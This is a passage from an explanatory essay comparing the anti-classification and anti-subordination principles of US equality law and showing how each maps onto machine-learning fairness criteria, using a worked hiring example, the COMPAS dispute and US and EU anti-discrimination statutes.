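# Anti-classification and anti-subordination: choosing a legal principle of equality for AI fairness

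## What do the two principles say, and why must an AI developer choose between them?

Anti-classification and anti-subordination are rival accounts of what anti-discrimination law is for. Under anti-classification, it is wrong to treat a person differently because of a protected trait, whatever the purpose. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Under anti-subordination, it is wrong to create or maintain a group's lower social standing, and the law may act to end that standing, even by taking the protected trait into account. American lawyers developed both ideas in disputes over schools, jobs and university places.

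Employers, lenders and public agencies now score people with machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Anyone who wants the scores to be fair has to decide what fair treatment means, and anti-classification and anti-subordination define it differently. Some designs satisfy both principles. But sometimes the most direct way to narrow a gap between groups is to use information about who belongs to which group, and then the developer has to choose between the principles.

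The scholarly debate began in 1976, when the law professor Owen Fiss published *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. The clause, part of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". Courts had come to read this as a ban on discrimination. Fiss thought this too narrow and proposed a "group-disadvantaging principle": a state may not adopt a law or practice that "aggravates or perpetuates the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". He meant a social group that has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power, with Black Americans as the central example. As Driver (2024) points out in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, Fiss was writing when affirmative action was new and the Supreme Court had avoided ruling on its first case on the subject, in 1974, and he wanted to keep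 judges from striking the programmes down in the name of colour-blindness.

The present labels came later. Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, contrasted the two principles by name and credited Fiss with founding the anti-subordination tradition. They argued that equal citizenship cannot be achieved in a deeply stratified society, so the law should reform the institutions that keep oppressed groups in a lower social position. A year later, Siegel wrote in *Equality Talk* that, under the anti-subordination principle, a state does wrong when its practices "enforce the inferior social status of historically oppressed groups".

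The best-known statements of anti-classification come from judges. "In the eyes of government, we are just one race here," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1995. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Supreme Court wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes the premise as being that the Constitution protects each person as an individual, whatever their group, so government may classify people by race only to remedy a particular wrong.

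### Brown, a quota, a test and a scholarship

The Supreme Court held segregated public schools unconstitutional in Brown v. Board of Education (1954), and lawyers on both sides cite the case in support of their principle. Anti-classification lawyers say segregation was wrong because it assigned children to schools by race, while anti-subordination lawyers say it was wrong because the assignment conveyed a message of Black inferiority. Both theories lead to the same judgment, which is partly why the disagreement could stay hidden for twenty years.

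Both camps also claim Justice Harlan, who dissented alone when the Court upheld segregated railway cars in Plessy v. Ferguson (1896). Harlan called the Constitution "color-blind", and in the same passage denied that the country had any caste. *The Prejudice of Caste*, a law review article on the dissent, argues that conservatives adopted the opinion as a defence of colour-blindness and obscured its attack on caste. The history in *Equality Talk* helps to explain why the colour-blind reading gained ground. After Brown, segregationists went to court to dispute the evidence that segregation harmed Black children. Judges could avoid that dispute by holding that the state may not sort pupils by race.

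The two principles give different answers when a racial distinction is meant to help. Suppose a medical school reserves a fixed number of places for Black applicants. Under anti-classification, this is wrong for the same reason that a cap on Black applicants would be wrong. Under anti-subordination, the two policies are opposites, because the cap keeps a group down and the reserved places raise it. Fiss's encyclopedia entry *Racial Discrimination* acknowledges that the rejected white applicant loses a place because of something he cannot control and that has nothing to do with merit. Some defenders of such programmes reply that nobody has a right to be selected by grades. More of them, Fiss reports, concede the unfairness and accept it as a regrettable consequence of ending a caste structure.

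A neutral test is a harder case because race appears nowhere in it. Suppose an employer uses a verbal test that screens out most applicants from one group. If the employer doctors the scores, or chooses a verbal test for manual work, to keep Black applicants out, then race is the real criterion and both principles condemn the result. The case is difficult when the job requires verbal skill, the test measures it, and the group still fails in large numbers. Anti-classification, which Fiss calls the process school, finds nothing unlawful because nobody used race. On this view, helping the group is a welcome by-product of the law, not its purpose. Anti-subordination, which he calls the effects school, treats the test as the functional equivalent of race and would forbid it unless the employer's interest were "compelling" and not merely legitimate.

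Whether anti-classification permits a scholarship for a disadvantaged group depends on how the donor defines the group. Anti-classification rules out a scholarship open only to Black students, though anti-subordination ordinarily allows it. A scholarship for students from poor families does not classify by race, even if the donor knows that many recipients will be Black. But Siegel observed in 2011 that some advocates of colour-blindness had begun to attack neutral rules too when the motive behind them was racial. If a racial motive is enough to violate anti-classification, wording a rule neutrally will often not be enough to satisfy the principle.

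Anti-subordination does not automatically support race-conscious admissions either. Driver cites many writers who opposed these programmes because they thought the programmes themselves lowered the standing of Black people. Justice William O. Douglas, a liberal, wrote in 1974 of "a stamp of inferiority". Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly made the same charge, as did Derrick Bell, a leading scholar of race and law on the left, in 1979. Fiss had answered this objection in a sentence or two. He said that a policy that impaired the status of Black people would be invalid, but he doubted that anyone believed preferential admissions did so. Driver finds that reply far too quick, and it is hard to disagree, since Douglas had already raised the objection in 1974. A person can therefore accept anti-subordination and still need evidence about what a given preference does to the people it is meant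 to help.

### Deciding what counts as a classification

Balkin and Siegel argue that anti-classification, which looks like the easier rule to apply, requires more than checking whether a decision used the trait. A court must first decide which practices are classifications, and in their view these decisions follow judgments about status that are often unspoken.

In 1992, for example, police in Oneonta, a small town in New York State, were looking for a young Black man suspected of an attack, and tried to question every Black male student at the local university. A federal appeals court held in Brown v. City of Oneonta (2000) that this was not a racial classification, because the officers were following a victim's description. Also in 2000, a federal court in Texas held that the race questions on the census were not a racial classification either. Both practices sort people by race in the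 everyday sense, so the use of race alone cannot be what separates them from a racial preference in admissions. Balkin and Siegel suggest that the difference depends on a view about which uses of race degrade people. *The Trouble with Classifications*, a more recent article, draws on the philosophy of language to argue that courts cannot define the boundaries of a category such as "race" without some theory of what kind of category it is, and that in practice they shift between different theories of meaning.

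A software developer who records applicants' race only to check the results afterwards is doing much the same thing as the census. Whether this counts as treating anyone differently is unclear from the rule's wording.

Defenders of anti-classification answer that every rule has unclear edges and that most cases fall nowhere near them. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts has defended its tests as "commonsense," easy to administer, and a check on judges' discretion. Defenders also argue that constitutional rights belong to individuals, and that a person turned away because of race gains nothing from hearing that his group is doing well. Finally, they worry that a rule that depends on judgments about status is only as good as the official who makes them. Driver, who does not oppose anti-subordination, supplies the best evidence for this worry. The majority in Plessy said that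 separate railway cars did not stamp Black people as inferior, and the Court reasoned similarly in Korematsu v. United States (1944), when it upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans. The judges in both cases at least purported to look for subordination and reported finding none, but a flat ban on sorting by race would have stopped them.

Each side seems to have found a real weakness in the other. Anti-classification requires some judgment about status in borderline cases, whereas anti-subordination requires it in every case.

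Siegel's 2011 article describes a third position, which she calls antibalkanization. She found it in the opinions of the Supreme Court's swing justices, who sometimes upheld race-conscious measures and sometimes struck them down. She argues that these justices were concerned with social cohesion, which they saw as threatened by both extreme racial inequality and heavy-handed racial remedies. In Parents Involved (2007), a case about school integration, Justice Anthony Kennedy voted against a plan that assigned individual pupils by race, but wrote that school boards could pursue integration by neutral means, such as choosing where to build a school. On this view, the aim may be race-conscious as long as the means do not single people out in ways that divide them.

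Siegel is unsure whether antibalkanization is a separate idea of equality or only a limit on how governments pursue equality, and she asks whether keeping race out of sight protects the existing order. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that argues for colour-blindness, rejects antibalkanization as a misreading of the clause. Kennedy retired in 2018, and the 2023 Harvard decision is closer to colour-blindness than to anything he wrote. Still, many AI developers would recognise the combination of a group-conscious aim and neutral means, since it describes a team that checks results by group while building a model and then gives the finished model no group data.

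### The legal terms, and whom each law binds

US law has no statute called "anti-classification", but it has narrower terms that are closer to one principle or the other. Disparate treatment, which is closer to anti-classification, means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, which is closer to anti-subordination, means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and it can be unlawful even without proof of intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, covers both.

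Disparate impact comes from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court barred a company from using tests and educational requirements that excluded Black workers, who had attended inferior schools, and that the company could not tie to the job. Later cases turned this into three steps:

1. The worker shows that a test excludes a disproportionate number of people from the group.
2. The employer must then show that the test measures performance in the job.
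3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to another test that works equally well and excludes fewer of the group.

Fiss (2019), in *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, takes Griggs as proof that anti-subordination is already part of American law. Duke Power had not run the schools, so if the only wrong were discrimination by the company, Fiss argues, there would be no reason to make it answer for the schools' failings, and still less to make it adopt a less harmful test. He calls discrimination "an instrument for achieving the wrong, not the wrong itself". But anti-classification can also explain part of this law. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the Supreme Court set out the third step and described the worker's showing as evidence that the employer's test was a pretext. An employer who rejects an equally good test with a smaller gap may well be hiding intentional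 discrimination, and an anti-classification lawyer can support the third step for that reason alone. Disparate impact is also much milder than Fiss's effects school would like, because a job-related test survives unless someone finds a less harmful one that works as well, and no employer has to hire people who cannot do the work.

European Union law uses a parallel pair of terms. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. EU law also uses the term "positive action" for measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantage linked to a protected trait. Under American constitutional law, by contrast, courts apply strict scrutiny when a public body classifies people by race. The body must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling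 interest, even when it is meant to help.

The US Constitution restrains only public bodies. The Fourteenth Amendment covers the states, and since Bolling v. Sharpe (1954) courts have held the federal government to the same standard under the Fifth. A private company that discriminates does not violate equal protection, but Congress closed most of that gap by statute, one sector at a time, as the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes.

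| Law | Whom it binds | Protected traits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection (Fourteenth and Fifth Amendments) | State and federal public bodies | Race above all; courts review some other traits, such as sex, less strictly |
| Title VII (1964) | Employers, employment agencies, labour unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, pregnancy |
| Title VI (1964) | Any organisation that receives federal funds | Race, colour, national origin |
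| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Those who sell, let, advertise or finance housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Banks and other creditors | Includes race, sex, age, national origin, marital status, receipt of public assistance |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employers, public services, businesses open to the public | Disability |

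The law that applies to a hiring model can therefore depend on who uses it. A city that uses the model to hire firefighters must satisfy both the Constitution and Title VII. A private retailer must satisfy Title VII if it has at least fifteen employees. In the EU, equal treatment directives apply to both public and private employers through the national laws that implement them.

### Where the choice enters a model

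Legal scholars brought this old dispute into the study of data about ten years before most companies had to think about it. In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, Lerman (2013) worried about people whom large datasets miss altogether, and suggested that they might need a doctrine of "data antisubordination". *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in final form in the *California Law Review* in 2016, set the terms of the discussion. It assessed data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large collections of records, against Title VII.

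Barocas and Selbst argue that a model learns from past decisions, so it can inherit the prejudice of those who made them. It can also pick up patterns that are real and useful to the employer but exist because of earlier exclusion. Usually nobody intended the result, so a claim of deliberate discrimination fails. Disparate impact is then the best remaining claim, but an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and finding things that predict is all that data mining does. They concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless its use". The obvious repair is to adjust the model's results afterwards, but that means acting on group membership, which is where anti-classification and anti-subordination conflict. In their view, more effort to stamp out prejudice would not solve the problem, because it remains even when prejudice is absent.

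A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, discusses one of the article's examples, an admissions program built on the past decisions of a school's staff, which had been racist and sexist. According to an account quoted in the review, the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The reviewer is rightly alarmed by that phrase, because much the same could be said of almost any model trained on human decisions.

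A developer faces this choice at several points in building a model, such as one that ranks applicants for a sales job. The first is the target, the outcome the model learns to predict, which might be supervisors' past ratings of staff. If supervisors rated Black staff lower because of their race, the ratings are objectionable under both principles, and a less biased measure, such as actual sales, would be better under either. If supervisors rated staff honestly but the ratings reflect unequal schooling, only anti-subordination gives a reason to look for another target.

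The developer must next decide which inputs to use. Deleting the race column is easy, but other variables, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected trait without naming it. In a lecture titled *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) said that there is no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes worrying, or at which a variable is relevant enough to keep anyway. Someone has to choose both thresholds, because the data don't determine them.

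The training objective is the quantity the software is trained to improve, which by default is accuracy over all applicants. A developer can add a penalty for gaps between groups, but training then requires data on each person's group, even if the finished model never receives it. Whether this use of group data counts as classifying people is again the question Balkin and Siegel raise.

The two principles conflict over where to set the threshold, the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose a company has 240 interviews to give, with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. A single cut-off of 70 points selects 180 people from A and 60 from B. The selection rates, or the shares of each group's applicants who are chosen, are 30% and 15%, so the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.5. To equalise the rates at 24%, the company could raise the cut-off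 for A to 73 and lower it for B to 66, which selects 144 and 96. This would take interviews from 36 people in A who scored at least 70 and give them to 36 people in B who scored less. An anti-classification lawyer would say those 36 people from A have a complaint, and would see little more to discuss. An anti-subordination lawyer would ask why the scores differed to begin with, and what happens to group B if every employer in town keeps the single cut-off.

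The audit comes last and tests whether the system is fair. One kind of audit changes the race on an otherwise identical application to see whether the score changes. Another compares selection rates between groups. The model in this example, with its single cut-off, could pass the first audit perfectly and still have an impact ratio of 0.5 on the second. A company that never collects data on race cannot run the second audit directly. A team that leaves out the race column, trains for accuracy and sets one cut-off has therefore leaned towards anti-classification, even if no one on the team knows the term.

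## What does each principle become when written as a fairness criterion?

Computer scientists usually express fairness as an equation, called a fairness criterion, that relates a person's group, the decision made about them, and how they would have turned out if chosen. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) observes that each criterion encodes its own conception of equality. Most of the debate concerns six criteria, and a single hiring decision can show how they differ.

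A company has 400 jobs to fill and 1,000 applicants. Its model gives each applicant a high, medium or low score, and each score means the same thing in both groups.

| Score | Chance of success in the job | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Low | 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| All applicants | | 600 | 400 |
| Would succeed if hired | | 360 | 170 |

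The last row is calculated from the others. In group A, 0.8 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 360 people would succeed, which is 60% of the group. The same calculation for group B gives 170 people, or 42.5%. These percentages are called base rates. The table doesn't show why they differ. One possible reason is that group B had worse schools, and whether that matters depends on which of the two principles is applied.

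In the equations below, G is a person's group and S is the score. H = 1 means the company hires the person, and Y = 1 means the person would succeed.

### Blindness

A blind model does not receive the protected trait as an input when it decides. Written as an equation, blindness is a condition on pairs of people:

$$h(x) = h(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_u = x'_u$$

Here x is an applicant's whole record, x_u is the record without the protected traits, and h is the hiring rule. The rule must give the same answer to two applicants whose records differ only in race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the legal term "anti-classification" for this condition. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, also treat "fairness through unawareness", computer science's usual name for blindness to protected traits, as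 an instance of the legal principle.

A blind company that wants as many successes as possible hires the 400 high scorers, 300 from A and 100 from B. The selection rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, so the impact ratio is 0.50. The company can expect 0.8 × 400 = 320 successes, and no other choice of 400 people has a higher expected total.

That gap comes from combining blindness with the wish to hire people who will do well. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that a rule giving everybody the same decision also passes the blindness test. A lottery passes it too. If the company drew 400 names from a hat, it would hire about 240 people from A and 160 from B, at equal rates, but could expect only 212 of them to succeed.

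The equation matches the legal principle well but not exactly. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Such a test satisfies the equation, which checks only whether race is an input and has no term for motive. Most anti-classification lawyers would still condemn the test because race was the reason for it. Some researchers have tried to strengthen the criterion by also banning proxies, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every useful input correlates with group membership to some degree. A model that ignores group membership can also misjudge a whole group when the same record predicts different things in different groups.

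### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(H=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(H=1 \mid G=B)$$

With 400 jobs for 1,000 applicants, both rates must be 40%, which means 240 people from A and 160 from B. The company hires 240 high scorers from A, and all 100 high scorers plus 60 medium scorers from B. Expected successes are 0.8 × 240 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 302.

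Compared with the blind rule, 60 high scorers in A lose a job and 60 medium scorers in B gain one. Each swap replaces a 0.8 chance of success with a 0.5 chance, so the expected number of successes falls by 18. The 200 medium scorers in A gain nothing, although they have the same score as the 60 people in B who gained jobs. The 200 low scorers in B, half of the group the adjustment is supposed to help, also gain nothing.

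Of the criteria here, demographic parity is usually the closest to anti-subordination, because it is based on who gets the jobs, and unequal preparation does not excuse a gap between groups. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports a distinction consistent with this from Wachter and colleagues, who call criteria that require equal decision rates across groups "bias-transforming" because such criteria do not treat existing social bias as a neutral starting point.

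Corbett-Davies and Goel, however, describe demographic parity as closely related to anti-classification, because it makes the decision statistically independent of group. Both descriptions are reasonable. After the adjustment, knowing that someone got a job does not help anyone guess that person's group, which sounds like a world where race does not matter. But to achieve this, the company had to look up every applicant's group and apply two different standards.

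A blind company could narrow the gap, for example by holding a lottery among all 700 high and medium scorers. It would hire about 286 people from A and 114 from B, which would raise the impact ratio only to 0.60 and reduce expected successes by 51, to 269. Group-specific thresholds close the gap entirely and reduce expected successes by only 18. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a general proof that, among all rules that satisfy demographic parity, the most useful one has a different threshold for each group. So the rule that equalizes hiring rates with the least loss of usefulness is also the one that anti-classification most plainly forbids.

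Demographic parity can also fail anti-subordination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against that group. In the example, the company could fill all 160 of B's places with B's low scorers. The selection rate would still be 40% for both groups, but only about 32 of the 160 would succeed, and next year a manager could cite that record as a reason to stop hiring from B.

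For some decisions, equal rates make little sense under either principle. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) gives the example of allocating medical resources by patients' risk factors, which violates demographic parity whenever the groups differ in risk.

### Equal chances for people who would succeed

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed to compare only the people who deserve a favourable decision. Their criterion, "equal opportunity", requires equal true positive rates:

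$$\Pr(H=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(H=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

The true positive rate is the share of capable people (those who would succeed if hired) whom the company hires. Under the blind rule, it is 67% in A (240 of 360) and 47% in B (80 of 170). Everyone faces the same cut-off, but a capable person in B has a worse chance of being hired because a larger share of B's capable people have medium or low scores.

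To equalise the rates, let the company replace m high scorers from A with m medium scorers from B:

$$\frac{240 - 0.8m}{360} = \frac{80 + 0.5m}{170}$$

The solution is m ≈ 38. The company hires about 262 people from A and 138 from B, and 58% of the people in each group who would succeed if hired get a job. The impact ratio rises to 0.79, just under the 0.8 that US agencies have used as a rough warning level, and expected successes fall to about 309. As before, high scorers in A lose out to medium scorers in B, but this time only 38 do.

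Under anti-classification, that smaller number is no defence, since each of the 38 can say that a lower-scoring applicant got the job because of group membership. Anti-subordination gives a different reason for doubt, which is that the criterion takes the 360 and the 170 as given. If bad schools are why only 170 people in B would succeed, then equal opportunity shares out the jobs in proportion to numbers that reflect the effects of those schools. Wachter and colleagues call criteria based on equal error rates "bias-preserving" for this reason.

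Under equal opportunity, a more accurate model can move the company further from equal selection rates. If the company could predict perfectly who would succeed, it could hire 75% of those people in each group, about 272 from A and 128 from B, and all 400 would do well. The impact ratio would be 0.71, lower than with the imperfect scores.

Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups, and they think a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". They also argue that their criterion shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This is a serious argument for anyone who believes the outcome is worth predicting, but it doesn't address complaints about how the outcome came to be unequal.

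Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, the share of would-be failures whom the company hires:

$$\Pr(H=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(H=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

At the equal-opportunity solution the false positive rates are 22% in A and 17% in B, so the company has to adjust further to satisfy equalised odds. Its best option is to hire about 255 people from A and 145 from B, which gives a true positive rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 21% in both groups. With 145 places for B, the company would otherwise take the 100 high scorers and 45 medium scorers and expect about 103 successes, but under equalised odds it can expect only 96. It must therefore choose less well in B than it could, for instance by taking 21 low scorers in place of medium scorers. The method of Hardt and colleagues does this with partly random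 thresholds.

| Hiring rule | Hired from A and B | Impact ratio | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Success rate among hires (A, B) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 300, 100 | 0.50 | 67%, 47% | 25%, 9% | 80%, 80% | 320 |
| Equal true positive rates | 262, 138 | 0.79 | 58%, 58% | 22%, 17% | 80%, 72% | 309 |
| Equalised odds | 255, 145 | 0.85 | 57%, 57% | 21%, 21% | 80%, 66% | 300 |
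| Equal selection rates | 240, 160 | 1.00 | 53%, 65% | 20%, 22% | 80%, 69% | 302 |

Equalised odds does worse here than equal selection rates on both the impact ratio and expected successes. Economists call such a policy Pareto dominated, meaning that another available policy is better on at least one aim and no worse on the others. In a much revised version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that formal criteria typically lead to dominated policies, whether they limit disparities or the influence of protected traits. One of their examples is college admissions, where popular definitions of fairness would make a college's student body less diverse than it could otherwise be.

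All these losses depend on what the company counts as success. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, objects to the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because a model's accuracy is measured against an outcome that someone chose to record. If "success" means a good rating from a supervisor, and supervisors underrate people from B, then medium scorers in B may really have a 0.7 chance of doing the job well. Equal selection rates would then lose 6 successes instead of 18. If the chance were 0.8, they would lose none. This doesn't show that the loss is always illusory, but a company that cites the figure of 18 should be able to defend its measure of success.

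### Calibration, and why it conflicts with equal error rates

A score is calibrated when it means the same thing in every group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

The example is calibrated by construction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites work showing that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, also tends to produce calibration. Calibration suits anti-classification well because a decision-maker who can trust the score has no reason to ask which group a person belongs to.

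Calibration is a weak protection, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by rating applicants only on their neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts. In the hiring example, the company could do something cruder and replace the individual scores in B with the group average of 0.425. The scores would still be calibrated, because that number is accurate for B as a whole. The company would then hire A's 300 high scorers and 100 of A's medium scorers, and nobody from B.

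The best-known dispute over calibration concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with one equation:

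$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people for whom the prediction comes true. In the hiring example, the company's blind rule gives a PPV of 0.8 in both groups, so it hires one person who fails for every four who succeed. In A, 240 successes bring 60 failures with them. There are 240 would-be failures in A, so the false positive rate is 60/240, or 25%. In B, 80 successes bring 20 failures, out of 230 would-be failures, and the rate is 8.7%. The equation gives the same results:

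- Group A: (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.667 = 0.25
- Group B: (0.425 / 0.575) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.471 = 0.087

Suppose the company kept the PPV at 0.8 in both groups and made the true positive rates equal. The last two terms would be the same for A and B, but the first would be 1.5 for A and 0.74 for B, so A's false positive rate would have to be about twice B's. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV had to give them unequal error rates.

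Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They required calibration and "balance", which means that would-be successes have the same average score in both groups, and so do would-be failures. If the example's scores are treated as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, would-be successes average 0.68 in A and 0.57 in B, while would-be failures average 0.48 in A and 0.32 in B.

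A short calculation shows why no cleverer scoring could fix this. Suppose would-be successes averaged a in both groups and would-be failures averaged b. A group with base rate p would then have an overall average of pa + (1 − p)b. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, so:

$$p = pa + (1-p)b, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p(1-a) = (1-p)b$$

For given values of a and b, only one base rate p can satisfy this, unless a = 1 and b = 0. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have scores that are both calibrated and balanced only if the model predicts perfectly.

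Base rates would be expected to differ if one group has had worse schools, worse jobs or harsher policing, so the criteria conflict in the cases that matter most to anti-subordination. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination. They still think it misleading to call a model unfair for predicting those differences accurately, and they prefer a single threshold applied to the best available estimate of each person's risk. In an example from Broward County, they suppose that a 25% risk of violent reoffending justifies detention before trial. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some lower-risk white defendants would be jailed while higher-risk Black defendants went free, and since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, Black communities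 would suffer much of the resulting harm.

That argument is strong if arrests measure crime fairly, but Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves doubt that they do for minor offences. It also applies poorly to hiring, because a job benefits the person who gets it and gives standing to their group.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues took another approach, which compares individuals and does not mention groups at all:

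$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

M(x) is the set of probabilities the rule assigns to person x, such as a 70% chance of a job. D measures how differently the rule treats two people, and d measures how different they are for the purpose at hand. The difference in treatment must never exceed the difference between the people.

Suppose d is the difference in two applicants' chances of success. People with equal scores are then at distance zero and must have equal chances of a job, so all three adjusted rules in the table of hiring rules fail. Equal selection rates, for example, give a medium scorer in B a 60% chance and a medium scorer in A none. The blind rule also fails, because it hires every high scorer and no medium scorer. Their chances of a job differ by 1, although their chances of success differ by only 0.3. Sharp cut-offs like this are very common in hiring, but they are hard to reconcile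 with the idea that similar people deserve similar treatment. The best rule that satisfies the formula is a weighted lottery, with a 67% chance for high scorers, 37% for medium and 7% for low. It selects 282 people from A and 118 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.63 and about 274 expected successes.

What the formula requires depends on d. Suppose that d compares each person's standing within their own group, so that someone at the 70th percentile of B counts as similar to someone at the 70th percentile of A. Any rule that satisfies the formula must then select both groups at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues connect this kind of adjustment to a philosophy of affirmative action based on the idea that the original measure misses potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources.

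The same formula can therefore serve either principle. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure of similarity, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Publishing the measure at least lets people see the disagreement, but it does not tell a regulator which measure to choose. Choosing one means settling most of the argument between anti-classification and anti-subordination.

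### What happens when the groups change places

Each of the group criteria above, from demographic parity to calibration, stays the same if A and B are swapped. Suppose that A, the group with more high scorers, is the one with a long history of exclusion, and that its members happen to be better prepared for this particular job. Equal selection rates would still move 60 jobs from A to B. The criterion would be satisfied, but the jobs would go from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one, which anti-subordination does not support.

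A criterion that followed anti-subordination would need to specify which group has the lower standing, and G, S, H and Y do not contain that information. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) distinguishes a condition of "minimal justice" from prioritarianism. Minimal justice requires that worse-off groups get at least the same weight as others, so an identical standard for all groups satisfies it. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, requires extra weight for those groups. The parity criteria satisfy minimal justice but do not include the extra weight that prioritarianism requires.

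Xiang and Raji raise the same issue from the legal side. American law on race and sex also applies symmetrically, and white men brought many of its landmark cases to challenge policies meant to help minorities. They suggest that researchers who propose fairness definitions consider whether they would want members of a majority to use those definitions against a minority.

They also found that papers on machine-learning fairness rarely name anti-subordination as a goal, even when their methods might advance it. Six years later, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) repeated the complaint that the field has concentrated on anti-classification. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) complains that fairness methods overwhelmingly rely on protected traits and so conflict with anti-classification as courts now apply it. The two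 complaints are compatible because many methods use group data, which troubles anti-classification lawyers, to reach a symmetric equality that is not quite what anti-subordination lawyers wanted.

### Technical words, legal words, and limits on conduct

Xiang and Raji argue more broadly that computer scientists have borrowed legal terms without their legal meaning. In technical papers, "disparate treatment" often means that a model uses a protected trait, and "disparate impact" means that outcomes differ between groups. In court, disparate treatment depends on whether someone acted with discriminatory intent, which a model cannot have, and unequal outcomes are only the first of three steps in a disparate impact case. The blind rule in the example has a disparate impact under the technical definition, which has no further steps, but in court the company could probably defend the rule because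 the scores do predict success.

The meaning of "affirmative action" has shifted in the same way. Dwork and colleagues use "fair affirmative action" for a method that guarantees statistical parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible. Xiang and Raji reply that the Supreme Court had already rejected racial quotas and point systems in university admissions. In 2019 the Court still let universities weigh race as one factor among many, but its 2023 Harvard decision largely ended that. In the example, equal selection rates amount to reserving 160 places for group B, which is very hard to distinguish from a quota. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Xiang and Raji also noticed that universities had fared better in the admissions cases when they were vague about how they used race. This creates a perverse incentive, because a developer who copied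 them would make the model more opaque.

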